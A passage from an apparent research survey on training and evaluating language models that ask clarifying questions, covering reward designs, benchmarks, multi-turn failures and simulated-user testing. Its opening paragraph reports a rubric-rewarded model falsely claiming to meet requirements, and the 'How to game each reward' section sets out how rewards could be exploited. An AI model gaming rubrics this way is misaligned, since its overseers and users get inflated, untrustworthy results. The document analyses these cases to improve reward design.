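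Models can learn to exploit rubrics. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that was trained with rubric rewards on science tasks and increasingly claimed to meet the requirements without supplying the content. After 600 training steps, a search for such claims flagged 75.2% of its responses. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses and was told to ignore these claims, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Vijayvargiya and colleagues reduced this risk by using one model as the judge in training and another in testing, and by measuring success with software tests.

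### SpeakRL: a point for a good question

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakRL*, train a model to ask questions while it makes travel and restaurant bookings. Their reward is the simplest of the three:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{clarify}}.$$

The first part checks that the model has put its reasoning and its question in the required places. For the second, a language model gives 1 to a high-quality question and 0 to a poor one or to a reply with no question. The score depends on whether the question is relevant, clear and specific, follows from the conversation, and helps to complete the task.

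Acikgoz and colleagues say this teaches the model to balance asking with acting, but no part of the reward is for acting. The instructions tell the model to decide whether a question is necessary, yet it gets no clarification reward if it decides not to ask. Any balance has to come from the training data, about 25,000 synthetic conversations in which ambiguities arise at different points.

The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, then served simulated users whose requests could involve several bookings.

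| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 25.6 | 8.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.8 | 7.32 |
| DPO | 45.7 | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2 | 5.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1 | 6.28 |

SpeakRL's task completion rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, and its conversations were shorter. A timely question can save turns by preventing a wrong search or booking. But conversations end early when the model succeeds and run to the turn limit when it keeps failing, so a higher success rate would shorten the average even if the questions themselves saved no turns.

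The SpeakRL abstract describes a systematic analysis of reward design, but the experiments compare training methods, so they don't show which reward designs fail. Imitation wasn't enough, since supervised fine-tuning gained only 3 points. DPO did practically as well as SpeakRL. Its preference pairs contrasted conversations that succeeded through clarification with ones that skipped it and failed. Most of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model what happens when it doesn't ask, and having a judge score each question may add little.

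The test also closely resembled the training. Both used user goals from MultiWOZ, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, judged the questions and played the user.

### How to game each reward

The same question can earn very different rewards in the three systems.

| Model's behaviour | CLARITI | AskBench | SpeakRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for something the user has said | Lower reward, or almost none if most questions do this | −0.8 | Probably 0 |
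| Lists every possible detail in one message | May count as one question | +1.0 if the list covers the rubric | 1 if the judge finds it clear and specific |
| Asks one safe question and misses the rest | Up to full marks | +0.8 | 1 |
| Asks a sensible question that isn't needed | Low scores for answerability or redundancy | −0.8 | 1 |

AskBench's reward is the easiest of the three to maximize by asking a long list of questions. For the patient with chest pain, a model could ask for age, sex, medical history, medication, allergies, family history, onset, severity and the details of the tracing. This covers the four rubric items and earns the maximum reward, with no deduction for the other five. A list this long is no burden for the simulated user, but it would be for a person. The reward is 0.8 for partial coverage and 1.0 for full coverage, so a focused question at least earns most of the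 maximum.

CLARITI has the opposite weakness, as its reward doesn't penalise the model for failing to ask about missing information. All four of its scores are averages over the questions asked, so a single request for the error message could get full marks even if the issue lacked five other things. The diversity stage does stop the model from sending the same request every time, and in practice it asked three questions on average. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) addresses this weakness with a score that combines precision (the share of questions that were useful) and recall (the share of gaps they filled). Training on a reward based on this score improved both, and a model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks.

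SpeakRL offers the least protection. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions and could encourage long or repetitive ones. Questions started at about ten tokens and grew longer during training. The researchers interpret this as a sign of richer questions, but length can also raise the judge's score. *IntentRL* (2026), a system for research agents that is unrelated to Saparina and Lapata's method of the same name, subtracts points for repeated, insignificant and off-topic questions.

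Penalties can also teach a model when not to ask, if the training data includes clear requests. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the model 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and deducts 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. A direct answer to a clear request earns no bonus. The method also rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, much as STaR-GATE does. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous requests in PACIFIC, the financial dataset, and 26.0% of the clear ones. Since only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, roughly 60% of the requests the model asked about were clear.

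A more direct defence is to measure what the question changes. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the task several times from the same point, sometimes asking a particular question first and sometimes letting the model continue as it normally would. The difference in average results is the value of the question. If two flights are with the same airline but arrive at different times, asking when the user needs to arrive has value, but asking which airline they prefer has none, however well the question is worded. CLEAT repeats the measurements throughout training because a question becomes more valuable as the model learns to use the reply and less valuable as it learns to manage without it. With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, including both parts of AskBench.

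This approach requires the repeated task runs that CLARITI was designed to avoid, which would be expensive for software tasks. It also doesn't rule out the long list of questions. If a simulated user answers all nine medical questions and the diagnosis improves, the list looks worthwhile unless the score includes a penalty for taking up the user's time.

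## Where clarification fails: experiments on detection and follow-through

CLARITI and SpeakRL reward the question itself, but a successful exchange has four steps. The model has to notice that something is unclear, decide to ask, ask about the right thing, and use the reply. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole exchange succeeds $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time.

Treating the links as independent is a simplification, because a difficult request can make several of them more likely to fail. The exchange would succeed 90% of the time if every link failed on the same 10% of requests, but only 60% of the time if each link failed on a different 10%. One failure can also cause another, as when a model guesses too early and is then misled by its own guess.

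Errors in choosing the question or using the reply also make asking less worthwhile. If each step works 90% of the time, a question about Cambridge leads to the right city only 81% of the time, compared with 70% for a guess. Asking is then worthwhile only if the penalty for it is below 0.11, instead of below 0.3 when both steps always work.

### Noticing without asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* separates the first two links by giving models the same questions in two settings. It tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. In one setting, the model answered the question. In the other, it received a definition of ambiguity and judged whether the question was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano then checked the responses from the first setting for clarifying questions, including any that accompanied an answer. The table shows six of the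 models.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous (%) | Calls clear questions ambiguous (%) | Asks about ambiguous questions (%) | Asks, with retrieved text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

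GPT-4.1 recognised about three-quarters of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only two of the 575. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but ask rates on VagueBench were still low in 2026.

The first column overstates how well the models detected ambiguity, however. GPT-4.1 also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous, along with 52.2% of rewritten questions that spelled out a single meaning. On average, the ten models called ambiguous questions ambiguous only 12 percentage points more often than clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so for 5.4% of clear questions and 4.9% of ambiguous ones. The first two links are therefore both weak, and encouraging these models to act on their judgements would have produced many needless questions.

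The researchers repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages found by a search for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they made models ask for clarification less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ask rate fell to 0.5% on clear questions and 2.4% on ambiguous ones. The GPT models' rates could hardly fall because these models had rarely asked even without the passages.

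The passages also helped most models judge ambiguity. The average difference between the two kinds of question grew from 12 points to 21, with increases for nine of the ten models. This makes sense because many AmbigQA ambiguities appear only after some research. But the same passages made the models less likely to mention an ambiguity, perhaps because they treated relevant text as a sign that the question was answerable.

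When a system answers from documents, its search can make an ambiguous question look clear by returning support for only one answer. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. If the search returns a page about the 1982 film, the model can name its star and cite the page, and a user who meant the 2014 film has little reason to doubt the answer. The system could check whether the passages support different answers, and then ask which film the user means or list all three. It should also check the question for ambiguity before searching, because the search may return only one of the films.

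Guessing can do more damage when an agent acts for the user. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a chart record without asking for clarification, even though a break in the instruction's grammar suggested something was missing.

### Asking for too little

A model that asks a clarifying question can still misidentify what is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* compared models' explanations of ambiguity with people's and found that the models too often attributed it to a name shared by several people or things. They also too rarely identified questions that left their scope open. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle, so a model that looks for a shared name would ask the wrong question.

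Models also stop asking too soon. The benchmark from Zitnik Lab measures whether the facts a model has collected are enough to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it then gives. Suppose a hidden animal can swim and could be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. If the model asks whether it has gills and the reply is yes, the animal must be the shark. If the reply is no, three animals remain and the model has to keep asking.

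The tests included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several smaller models. On logic puzzles with two missing facts, models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the number of missing facts helped only slightly. But they solved the puzzles when given all the missing facts, so their difficulty was in collecting the information rather than using it.

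A poor first question did little lasting harm if the model kept looking for relevant facts. But in medical decision trees, where one finding determines what to ask next, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually collected all the facts.

Scoring only the final answers can hide these failures. In the MediQ interviews, a model with 30 billion parameters answers roughly 60–70% of cases correctly from the initial facts alone, so it would get credit for those cases even if its questions were useless.

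### Using the reply

Training a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't necessarily teach it to answer the original question after the user clarifies. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) studies this with PACIFIC, the collection of conversations about financial tables that ACT also used. In one conversation about a company that sells kefir, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales "in that period". The assistant asks which product category the user means, and the user replies, "Frozen Kefir."

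The reply is only two words long, but the model has to combine it with the rest of the conversation. It has to keep track of the user's request for a percentage, take the years 2018 and 2019 from an earlier message, and find the sales figures in the table ($1,434,000 and $1,617,000). Then it has to calculate the increase, 12.76%.

Su and Healey fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on PACIFIC conversations. They measured how often each model chose the right action and, when it did, how often its final answer was correct.

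| Measure (%) | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request: asks | 0.3 | 68.1 | 5.3 | 71.3 |
| Ambiguous request: correct answer after asking | 0 | 28.4 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Ambiguous request: asks and then answers correctly | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Clear request: answers directly | 99.9 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 99.1 |
| Clear request: correct when answering directly | 31.9 | 38.0 | 23.5 | 35.7 |

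Fine-tuning largely taught the models when to ask, but most of their answers after asking were still wrong. Llama's percentages are consistent with 320 ambiguous requests, where it asked a question in 218 cases and then answered 62 of those correctly. Multiplying the first two rows gives the third exactly, without assuming independence, because the second row covers only the requests that passed the first test.

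Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is the bottleneck. However, their measure doesn't isolate this step, because the simulated user gives the missing information only if the model's question matches the one in the dataset, and otherwise replies "irrelevant". A wrong answer can therefore come from asking the wrong question or from misusing the reply.

The models also had trouble with the tables themselves, since they got most of the clear requests wrong. Llama's accuracy after asking (28.4%) was about 75% of its accuracy on clear requests (38.0%), and Qwen's (18.0%) was about 50% of its own. If ambiguous and clear requests are otherwise equally difficult, the loss from ambiguity is still large, but smaller than the accuracies after asking suggest on their own.

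More training data of the same kind helped only a little. Adding one synthetic exchange to each training conversation raised Llama's overall accuracy from 34% to 38%, and adding more brought little further improvement. Varying the share of synthetic exchanges that involved clarification from 10% to 90% also made little difference.

Another experiment shows that detecting ambiguity and answering correctly after asking are separate skills. Su and Healey trained a version of Llama on conversations that included a one-sentence reason for each of the assistant's actions. GPT-4o was shown the assistant's actual choice when it wrote each reason, so the reasons revealed whether to ask. When the model received these reasons during the test, it asked a clarifying question for 96% of ambiguous requests, compared with 69% without them. But only 13% of its answers after asking were correct, compared with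 14% without the reasons.

### When the information arrives in pieces

A cleaner test of the fourth link gives the model the missing information whether or not it asks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting complete instructions into *shards*. The first shard states the general goal, and each of the others adds a detail. A simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn and chooses the one that best fits the conversation, so a clarifying question can bring out the relevant detail sooner.

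An earlier version of the paper, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), includes a problem in which Jay is preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then mentions his sister, his speed, the target and finally the melting. A model that responds before the last message will give three hours as the answer. It must then correct this to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving Jay with only 12 more.

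Models from 2026 still do worse when instructions are split across a conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* with 627 instructions covering programming, database queries, calls to software tools, mathematics, table captions and summaries. Splitting the instructions lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale and Grok 4.5's by 16.4. The older GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small Qwen3 14B lost 22.4. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so doing well on a complete request doesn't guarantee doing well in a conversation.

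Laban's team also tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

The 39% is a relative loss averaged over the same six kinds of task, and it comes from the original experiment, which covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on mathematics. The wording of the shards explains little of the loss. When the models received all the shards as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. The scoring also favoured the split version, because a model could make several attempts and the best one counted.

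In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both did much worse when Laban and colleagues split an instruction across two messages, which is about what happens when a user answers a clarifying question. The instructions were unusually complex, so a two-part restaurant booking should be easier.

### Lost ability or lost reliability?

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see whether models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become less consistent. With $S_{90}$ and $S_{10}$ as the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores, they defined

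$$\text{aptitude} = S_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = S_{90} - S_{10}.$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 83 to 71 in good runs and from 70 to 20 in bad runs. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable.

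The measure exaggerates this contrast. Four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100. On these tasks, a model has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 whether it solves a problem in eight runs out of ten or only two. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as lost reliability. The results show that models became much less likely to succeed, but they can't establish that the underlying ability was nearly intact.

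A model that fails in one conversation may succeed in another, so starting again can help. Setting the randomness in how models choose words to zero still left unreliability at around 30 points. Warning the model that details might arrive later raised scores by only about 1%.

### How an early guess does harm

Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had enough information, then relied too much on those early answers. The models also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. Their long replies probably made matters worse by adding assumptions that the user never stated.

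To test how a model's earlier replies affect its final one, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced each earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final reply again. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures, raising the success rate from 69% to 75%. Some results would have changed on any rerun, so not every failure that became a success shows that an earlier reply did harm.

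Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on calls to software tools but lowered them by 13.3 points on programming, where an earlier draft can be useful. The average result was almost the same when the replacement text was as long as the original replies, so the benefit didn't come simply from a shorter conversation.

This is one reason the four links aren't independent. A model that doesn't ask at the start usually guesses, and its guess can then interfere with the user's correction. The split-instruction test therefore doesn't fully isolate the fourth link, because some failures begin when the model answers too soon.

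Systems that search documents face a further problem because each new message can change what they look up, and a reply such as "the 2014 one" makes a poor search query by itself. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions into clues and tested ten models with seven search methods. Compared with complete questions, answers scored 5.1 F1 points lower when the system searched with all of the user's messages and 7.1 points lower when it used only the latest one.

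Even when the search found all the supporting passages for both versions of a question, the split version scored 11.6 points lower. The loss varied by model, however. Averaged over the search methods that used all of the user's messages, Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores, lost 5.4.

### Putting the request back together

If models handle complete requests better, a system can turn the conversation into a complete request. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) adds a second component that rewrites unclear messages as explicit instructions before the main model answers. The paper attributes the losses in multi-turn conversations to a gap between what users express and what models understand, not to a basic lack of ability.

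On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the details one at a time and 76.6 when a final message then repeated them all. It scored 90.9 when the first message of a new conversation contained all the same details. The earlier exchange evidently lowered the score even when one message contained every detail.

Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models to respond in a conversation as they would to a complete request, and calls the problem of missing details "largely closeable". The models learn to hold back an answer through ordinary fine-tuning, but the method uses a more detailed training signal for the final answer. This fits Su and Healey's finding that learning when to ask is easier for small models than learning to answer afterwards.

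Without retraining, a chatbot can combine the user's reply with the original request and answer the combined request from scratch. In the restaurant example, that request could be "Book me a table in Cambridge, Massachusetts", and the chatbot doesn't need anything it wrote earlier. If the user has spent an hour correcting a program, the chatbot also needs to keep the current draft.

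## Testing with simulated users and with people

In most experiments so far, one language model asks the questions and another answers them. How well the results apply to people depends on each test's definition of usefulness and how closely its simulated user behaves like a person.

### What "useful" can mean

| A question is useful if it... | Usual measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
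| comes at the right time | Precision, recall and F1 of the decision to ask | Whether it was the right question |
| brings information | Hidden facts per question, or the fall in entropy | Whether the information matters |
| improves the result | Correct answers or passed tests | How much work the user did |
| shortens the conversation | Number of turns | How hard each turn was |
| is easy to answer | Seconds, words or ratings of effort | Whether the reply helped |
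| pleases the user | Ratings of satisfaction | Whether the result is right |

A good score on one measure can hide a bad one on another. Suppose 30 of 100 requests need a question. A chatbot that asks about all 100 has perfect recall and a precision of 0.30, so its F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.30 \times 1}{0.30 + 1} \approx 0.46.$$

The first chatbot has also interrupted 70 people unnecessarily. A second chatbot that asks only nine questions, all necessary, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.30, which gives the same F1 of 0.46, but it guesses on the other 21 unclear requests. The second chatbot would be better for writing poems, and the first might be better for bank transfers.

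The *adjusted accuracy* in *CLAM* measures both the decision to ask and the final answer. A correct answer scores 1, or 0.8 if the model first asked about a question that was clear. With the same 100 requests, a chatbot that always asks and then always answers correctly scores $30 + 70 \times 0.8 = 86$. A chatbot that never asks scores 85 if it gets every clear request and half of the unclear ones right. The ranking therefore depends on the arbitrary value of 0.8.

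Tests are easier to interpret when they score what an agent learned separately from what it produced. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent questions a simulated client about incomplete requirements before it writes any code. Acceptance tests score the software, and a set of questions about the requirements scores what the agent learned. The two scores distinguish an agent that understood the client but wrote bad code from one that wrote good code for the wrong purpose.

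### Qulac and ClariQ

Some of the early tests were for search engines. Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas (2024), in *Corpus-informed Retrieval Augmented Generation of Clarifying Questions*, credit the Qulac dataset with introducing clarifying questions for web search. Crowdworkers wrote questions about ambiguous or many-sided queries, then answered them as users with different intents would. A question scored well if the search engine found more relevant documents with the question and its reply than without them.

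*ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes ClariQ, which extended Qulac for a public competition. Systems first rated how much each request needed clarification, from 1 to 4, and then picked a question from a large bank. The training data had 237 topics and 11,489 question-reply pairs.

One ClariQ request is about Fickle Creek Farm. When asked whether they want to know its location, the user replies no, they want to know where to buy the farm's products. The search improves even though the clarifying question was wrong, because the user states their real intent. A less helpful user would have said only "no". Krasakis and colleagues consider this kind of test noisy because the results depend on how cooperative the replies are and how well the search engine handles the longer query.

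In the competition's second stage, people talked to the best systems and rated their messages for relevance and naturalness. Aliannejadi and colleagues illustrate the difference between relevance and naturalness with a user who types "Zurich zoo". The system asks about opening hours, then asks whether the user wants to know how many elephants the zoo has. The second question is relevant because the user does want to know this, but it is unnatural because the user hasn't mentioned elephants.

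### Scoring open-ended questions: GuessingGame

Counting the hidden facts a question reveals requires a list of those facts. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) scores free-form questions without such a list. In the game, a language model has up to 50 turns to identify a hidden object, such as an abacus, by questioning a second model that has been given the answer. The study used 858 everyday objects.

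Their first measure tracks beliefs about the object's properties. After each reply, another model lists the properties that the reply supports and gives each a score $r$ of up to 1. The method multiplies the current belief in each property by $e^r$, gives new properties a starting weight of $e^r$, and rescales everything to add up to 1. Suppose the guesser asks what the object is made of and learns that it is shiny and metallic. Scores of 0.9 for metal, 0.7 for steel and 0.6 for aluminium produce beliefs of 39%, 32% and 29%. The information gain is the distance that the beliefs have moved:

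$$\text{gain} = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{\max(p_i,\, 10^{-12})},$$

where $p_i$ is the belief in property $i$ before the reply and $q_i$ the belief after it.

The second measure uses ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday facts such as "knives are used for cutting". It starts with every object in the graph and, after each reply, keeps only those with at least one property that the reply implies. If this reduces 800 candidates to 100, the question has gained $\log_2(800/100) = 3$ bits of information.

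Games with more informative questions tended to be shorter on both measures of information gain. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 43% reduction in expected game length for the belief measure and a 19% reduction for the ConceptNet measure.

The belief measure doesn't quite capture how well a question narrows down the object, though. Suppose the next reply reveals that the metallic object is a kitchen tool, with a score of 0.8. Because this property is new, the formula sets the earlier belief in it to $10^{-12}$, and the gain is about 18.4. If the reply had instead confirmed that the object was metal, with a score of 0.9, the gain would have been only about 0.1. High gains mostly come from questions that bring up new properties, even if those properties do little to identify the object. With the ConceptNet measure, the method can discard the right object and count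 this as progress if the graph lacks a link between that object and one of its properties.

The measures did help Hutson and colleagues find better instructions for the guesser. By default, Llama 3.3 70B identified 39.4% of the objects and often asked several similar questions in a row, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Its success rate rose to 80.0% when it couldn't ask the same type of question twice in a row, and to 97.4% when every question except a final guess had to be open-ended. Requiring open-ended questions also reduced the average number of questions in successful games from 23.3 to 8.3. But "What does it look like?" takes more effort to answer than "Is it metal?", and neither measure includes that effort.

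### What the simulated user knows

A simulated user has to be given information about what the real user wants, and it can easily reveal too much of it. The one in *CLAM* is given the unambiguous version of each question. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user is given the reference answer to each mathematics problem. Its instructions forbid it to hint at the answer but let it point out a wrong step, which helps the assistant locate the mistake. Even a single word can leak information. For example, the plural "individuals" helped a model name both winners of the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize.

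Test designers have tried several ways to limit these leaks. In VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues forbid the simulated user from giving clues when it deflects a question. *SWE-Clar* has a supervisor model check each of the client's replies for accuracy and scope before the coding agent sees it. *ClarEval* (2026), another coding benchmark, replaces the simulating model with a fixed script. This gives every agent the same user, but a script is less able to handle questions its writers didn't expect.

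Simulated users sometimes reveal more than their instructions allow. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* audited 667 simulated-user replies to each of two trained assistants. The simulated user was told to give one detail at a time, but 31% of its replies to one assistant and 20% to the other contained at least two hidden details. It rarely volunteered details on unrelated topics. Usually the assistant had asked about a general topic and received several facts at once, so a broad question could earn more credit than a precise one.

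### Simulated users compared with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both groups played customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%.

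| Share of messages (%) | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

People also revealed information more gradually than simulated users. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a simulated customer opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person asks for help with a return "under Sarah". When the customer gives the order number at the start, the test doesn't measure whether the agent knows when to ask for it.

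The success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, whose results often differed from the participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were also following written instructions, so even they may have been easier to help than real customers, who have to work out what they want.

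Asking a model to act more like a person doesn't reliably make it a more realistic simulated user. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini instructions based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem in search. Simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. A classifier could easily tell the model's sessions from real ones even after the model received examples of real, terse messages.

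The average success rate with simulated users can be close to the rate with real people even when the rates on individual tasks are wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six simulated success rates, from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%. But people succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where simulated users had always failed, and only 39.0% of the time on those where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time.

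Part of the first difference is probably due to chance, because each task had only five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task would fail all five runs about 17% of the time. Across all 115 shop tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Simulated users also predicted results less accurately for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average error of the simulated results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested only with simulated users would miss this gap.

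These errors can carry over into training. In the study by Suh and colleagues, training an assistant with a role-playing model raised its score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Its score with a simulator based on real users' messages rose only from 60.9 to 72.9, and people had no preference between the trained and untrained versions. Training with a larger role-playing model didn't produce a better assistant, but training with a larger simulator based on real messages did. Testing an assistant with a simulator it hasn't trained with is therefore an easy first check, though it can't replace a test with people.

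*SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, concludes that simulators based on detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating assistants. This may be compatible with the other results, since a simulator can rank assistants correctly while overstating how well they all do. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

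Real users can also change their goals partway through a task. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 recorded sessions of programmers working with AI agents. A language model classified the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. A clarifying question at the start of a task can't reveal a preference that the user hasn't formed yet.

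### How people respond to questions

People can ignore a clarifying question on a search page. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) covers more than 74.6 million times that Bing showed one above its results, with up to five clickable answers. Public data from this feature, described in *MIMICS* (2020), gives engagement as a level from 0 to 10, so readers can't tell what share of people answered.

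Clicks are also a poor measure of quality. In *MIMICS*, engagement was higher for longer queries, but human judges gave the best ratings to questions about single-word queries. According to the survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), people engaged more with specific questions. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found low satisfaction when a question came with only two answers, perhaps because the user wanted neither.

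In studies of product search, people answered a surprising number of questions. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, showed each participant a product from Amazon, hid it, and then had a system ask yes-or-no questions to find it. One version of the system corrected any wrong answers, while the other used the answers as given. The table also includes two similar studies, *Learning to Ask* (2024) and *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020).

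| Study | People | Questions answered per product | Right (%) | Unsure (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, corrected replies | 53 | 11.4 | 73.1 | 9.6 | 17.3 |
| Zou and colleagues, actual replies | 48 | 21 | 78.3 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| *Learning to Ask* | 26 | 9 | 77 | 11 | 12 |
| *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* | 21 | 15 | 95 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The error rates differ a lot, possibly because some systems asked clearer questions. Zou and colleagues found that participants answered a few questions wrongly almost every time. If 12.2% of replies are wrong and the errors are independent, 73% of conversations with ten questions contain at least one wrong reply. A recommender that permanently removes every item contradicting a reply would then usually remove the right product. The participants made these errors even though they had read the product's description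 minutes earlier.

Wrong replies also made people less patient. When the system corrected these replies, 77% of participants stopped because they had found the product and 14% because they were tired. When it used their actual replies, 38% stopped because they had found the product, 34% because they were tired and 22% because they thought the questions were irrelevant. With corrections, 83.9% of participants found the system helpful, compared with 66% without.

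These numbers probably overstate how many questions people would tolerate in everyday use. The participants were paid, each question took a few seconds, and the product pictures changed after every reply, so participants could see progress. In *Learning to Ask*, people answered nine questions on average but said afterwards that they were willing to answer six. People would probably have less patience with a chatbot that asks them for paragraphs about their career.

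### Satisfied users may check less

Earlier research cited in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that poor questions can make a search worse. The paper's own experiment shows that good questions can have drawbacks too. Each of its 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half answered two questions about their preferences before receiving a recommendation, and the other half received a recommendation immediately. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

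| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also accepted more faulty recommendations. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations matched their preferences, while the other group's were based on random preferences. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty recommendations hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so the questions seem to have made people more accepting in general, but no worse at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones.

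People also accepted faulty recommendations more often when the mistake concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%). A chatbot that asks whether someone will install a lock themselves may give the impression that it has accounted for everything about the installation, including the deadline. Satisfaction ratings can't reveal this problem, and neither can CollabLLM's human study, in which people rated their own documents.

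### What developers recommend and what agents do

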